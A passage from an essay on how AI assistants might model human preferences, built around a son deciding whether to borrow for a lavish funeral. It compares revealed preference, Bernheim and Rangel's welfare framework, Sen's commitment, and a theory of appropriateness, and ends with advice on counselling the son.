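|---|---|---|
| Holds a lavish funeral, as now | 0 | 0 |
| Holds a modest funeral while the neighbours expect a lavish one | −2 | −2 |
| Holds a modest funeral after the neighbours stop expecting more | −2 | +1 |

Either family would lose 2 units if it economised on its own. So an assistant should not simply suggest a modest funeral, even if it is certain the son would prefer one. It should help him pay, or help him find a way to lower the penalty, perhaps through an agreement among the neighbours.

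Critics can object that removing the neighbours' influence to find a person's true preference imposes an outsider's idea of the free self. Many other conditions change what people choose, and we don't remove their influence. Bernheim and Rangel, for example, count hunger as relevant to a person's welfare, and we don't say that a hungry man's real preference is the one he would have after eating. For many families, a funeral without neighbours would hardly be a funeral. An economist who calls the private choice the true one may only be describing people raised where relatives and neighbours expect little.

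Researchers could let people's own choices determine which obligations count as preferences, by subtracting only the pressures that people would pay to escape. Some villagers in Kenya, for example, paid to avoid announcing their earnings. Because this evidence comes from the people under pressure, it answers most of the objection that researchers are imposing their own judgment.

Bernheim and Rangel caution that a choice about which choices to face is just another choice, made in its own circumstances. The son might pay to escape the obligation on the day the moneylender calls, but pay to keep it on the day of the burial. Ranking one of these choices above the other would require a further choice, and so on without end. They conclude that choices alone can't justify giving priority to these higher-level choices.

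### Which choices should guide somebody else

Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to advise or decide for people without settling what they really want. They describe each choice situation as a pair:

$$G = (X, d)$$

$X$ is the set of options. The ancillary condition $d$ is a feature of the setting, such as which option the form presents as the default, that may change what people choose but that a planner should ignore when judging the result. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

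Suppose the son would choose a lavish funeral in public and a modest one in private. If the audience is an ancillary condition, neither funeral is unambiguously better, and the planner gets no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel would rather accept this ambiguity than overrule a choice without good grounds, though critics may find that unhelpful.

They suggest testing whether a condition is ancillary by imagining that the planner makes the decision instead. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. A condition that depends on who is choosing changes when the planner takes over, so the planner has to leave it out of the option's description.

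This test would probably split the social harm of a modest funeral into two parts. Guests go home hungry whoever planned the meal, but they blame the son only if he planned it. Suppose that blame makes up 2.5 of the 3 units. If a burial society fixed the size of all its members' funerals, the family would face a social harm of only 0.5, and its total difference would be −0.5. The family would be better off if the society chose the modest funeral, even though the family would choose the lavish one 88% of the time if it decided for itself. The villagers in Chongqing who used an official limit on banquets to ease their gift obligations seem to have been in a similar position.

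Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice mainly when the person has misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. The visitors do not want to be run over, so a planner should disregard their choice to step out.

The son could be mistaken in a similar way. He may not have worked out how quickly his debt will grow, or he may expect more contempt for a modest funeral than the neighbours would show. Evidence of either mistake would be a reason to set his choice aside. But if he understands the loan and judges the neighbours correctly, Bernheim and Rangel's framework gives no such reason, however heavy the obligation. It therefore lends little support to the claim that −1 is what the family really wants.

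### Acting for a reason other than one's own welfare

The son may neither enjoy lavish funerals nor fear his neighbours. In *Rational Fools*, Sen described two other possible motives, sympathy and commitment. The son acts from sympathy if he cannot bear his mother's distress at a poor funeral and will feel better for having spent the money. He acts from commitment if he spends it because he believes a son owes his father a proper burial, even though he expects to be worse off overall.

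Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, notes that sympathy is less of a problem for the standard theory of rational choice than commitment is. A modeller can account for sympathy by adding the mother's happiness to the son's reward function. But commitment separates what a person chooses from what is good for him. If the son acts from commitment, the +2 would correctly predict his choice but would not measure any benefit to him. An assistant that tried to maximise his welfare would talk him out of paying for the funeral, while one that deferred to his choices would help him pay. Sen's distinction is a reason for the assistant to ask him first what he thinks he owes.

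Commitment can also make choices look inconsistent. Suppose a man is arranging his father's funeral at a parlour that sells packages for 3,000 and 4,500 rand. He wants to save money but believes that nobody should give their father the cheapest burial on offer, so he pays 4,500. If the parlour had also offered a package for 2,000, he would have paid 3,000. His preference between the same two funerals appears to reverse, which violates the Weak Axiom just as Erna's choices of fruit did. A modeller who knows his rule can predict both choices, and can also predict that the parlour could cut his spending by a third by adding a package he will never buy.

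Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people may care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it. The son might accept a modest funeral that his mother chose but be unable to order one himself. Bernheim and Rangel would tell a planner to leave the chooser's identity out of the description of the funeral, whereas Sen holds that it can be part of what the son cares about.

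Sen also observes that people often have to choose before they have made up their minds. A family cannot delay a burial until it has weighed a father's honour against a daughter's school fees. It may follow custom simply because time has run out, and a modeller who then infers a settled preference from the funeral would be wrong.

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that if the son puts duty above money, he prefers doing his duty, and a modeller can write that into the reward function. If he avoids the cheapest package, the modeller can remove the inconsistency by describing the options as "the cheapest" and "not the cheapest". Sen accepts that a suitably broad theory of maximising can represent such choices. But the modeller has to know the son's rule to pick the right description, and a reward function that includes duty is no longer a guide to what would make the son better off.

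Some philosophers find it hard to see how people could act on anything other than their own goals, since adopting a duty seems to make it a goal. Sen replies in *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* that people can follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. Someone who lives among other people has reasons to take their goals into account too.

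In practice, commitment and obedience can look the same from outside. The son may sincerely endorse a duty that nobody ever allowed him to question. Sen's account still explains why he pays, but his endorsement is then weaker evidence that he would keep the custom if he could think about it freely.

### Doing what someone like him does

All of these accounts assume that the son compares his options in some way. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, argue that people mostly use a simpler process, in which they recognise what kind of situation they are in and what kind of person they are, then do what such a person does there. The theory models this process on how a language model continues a text. A network shaped by the person's culture predicts the next action from the present situation and the memories it brings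 up.

In the theory's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she likes apples, she will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. Her liking for apples and Bob's request both enter the prediction as context, and neither has a reward attached. In this theory, people infer their own preferences from their memories, identity and surroundings, so the son who has just paid for a lavish funeral may conclude that he is the kind of man who wanted one.

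Leibo and colleagues treat maximising as another learned habit. Economists and engineers learn to list the options, estimate the consequences and pick the best, and their colleagues penalise them if they don't. For instance, a journal will reject an economist's paper that breaks the accepted axioms of rational choice. Other experts work differently. The Hadza, hunters in East Africa, make very effective bows, but a study found that expert makers did not know some of the trade-offs in the design. Most justified their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or that the elders had taught them. This is good evidence that people can act well without calculating, but it doesn't show that they lack goals, since the bow makers presumably still want meat.

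The theory suits funerals in some respects. It allows for rules with arbitrary content, such as a cow for a man and a goat for a woman. It also distinguishes rules that people can state from habits they have absorbed through repetition. Under the theory, argument has little effect on these habits, which could be why families in South Africa changed so little when churches called for affordable funerals. Fear of the neighbours would explain it just as well. But Leibo and colleagues mainly aim to explain how people behave towards strangers they may never meet again, which is a very different situation from that of a family that owes its neighbours for the last funeral.

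One objection is that the theory portrays people as conformists. Leibo and colleagues reply that everyone has several identities, and that the situation affects which one is most prominent. The son is also a parent with school fees to pay, and perhaps a member of a church that preaches against extravagance. He might spend much less if he thought of himself in one of those roles.

The more serious objection, which Sen made to revealed preference, is that a theory that can reproduce any behaviour predicts none in particular. Leibo and colleagues say their theory can reproduce everything that economists explain with rewards, including the effects of incentives, and is simpler because it needs only one mechanism. But a network trained on a whole culture contains an enormous number of assumptions. They could answer that the network's predictions can fail, because it learns from a culture's texts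 and not from the behaviour it has to explain. That is a fair answer where the texts exist, but for the unwritten rules of a village, somebody would have to supply the precedents, much as economists supply people's tastes in their models.

### Where the predictions differ

The son's motives would lead to different behaviour if the right things changed.

| What changes | He fears the neighbours | He believes he owes it to his father | He does what sons like him do |
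|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will find out what the funeral cost | Spends less at once | Spends as much | Spends about as much, from habit |
| His father left a private letter asking for a simple burial | Spends as much, because the neighbours have not read it | Spends less | Depends on what other sons do with such letters |
| The neighbours stop expecting lavish funerals | Spends less at once | Spends as much, unless he comes to think that a simpler funeral honours his father equally well | Spends less once he has seen enough others do so |

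The table has no column for revealed preference because that view is consistent with every cell. Whatever the son does, a modeller can afterwards write a reward function that accounts for it.

Nobody appears to have tested funerals in this way, but the experiments with hidden income suggest that most people would act from more than one motive. The people in Senegal who kept giving to relatives when they could hide their winnings may have acted partly from commitment and partly from habit. Researchers could usefully ask about the father's letter, because it changes the son's reasons but not the neighbours' expectations.

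### What an assistant should do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI developers should stop treating preferences as the target. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so developers should look beyond preferences to those values and reasons. People may also have no fixed rate at which they would exchange one value for another. Modelling the son with a single reward function means assuming he has such a rate for his father's honour and his daughter's schooling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use such functions only for narrow tasks where people are willing to make the trade.

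They propose instead that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in them should help negotiate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) draws on their argument that people who rate AI answers are already applying such standards rather than expressing their own wishes. The paper adds that the usual training methods keep these judgements as they were when developers collected them. An assistant could therefore keep recommending expensive funerals after a village had agreed on cheaper ones.

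Negotiated standards could bring the pressure back in. The neighbours have a stake in how an assistant advises the son, and they might insist that it tell him to bury his father properly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour standards that promote mutual benefit, limit harm and could be agreed on by people with different values. That leaves open who takes part and what happens if they cannot agree. Still, people may find it easier to agree on how an assistant should behave than on how much a funeral should cost. Neighbours who disagree about the cow could all accept that the assistant should explain the loan honestly and keep the son's finances private.

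The accounts disagree less about how to advise the son now than their theories suggest. The assistant should check that he understands the interest and help him look for a cheaper lender, whether he wants the funeral, fears the neighbours or is doing his duty. It should not press him to economise alone, which would hurt him in the first two cases and offend his conscience in the third.

It should then ask him about this before he borrows, because his answers could open up other options. If he says he would be relieved to see everyone spend less, it could suggest that he talk to his burial society or church. If he is mainly worried about honouring his father, it could ask which parts of the funeral do that, and he may find that the vigil does but the hired tent does not. If he simply wants the feast, it can help him plan one with a loan he can repay.

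The assistant should interpret the son's answers with care, because they may depend on what it brings up first. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their lives as less satisfying after writing about bad memories. The son may likewise say he wants a modest funeral if the assistant starts with the debt, and the opposite if it starts with his father. It could raise both before asking what he wants to do. It should also be careful about telling him what other families spend. If people do what others like them do, an assistant that gives every family in a district the same examples will gradually change the custom it is describing.
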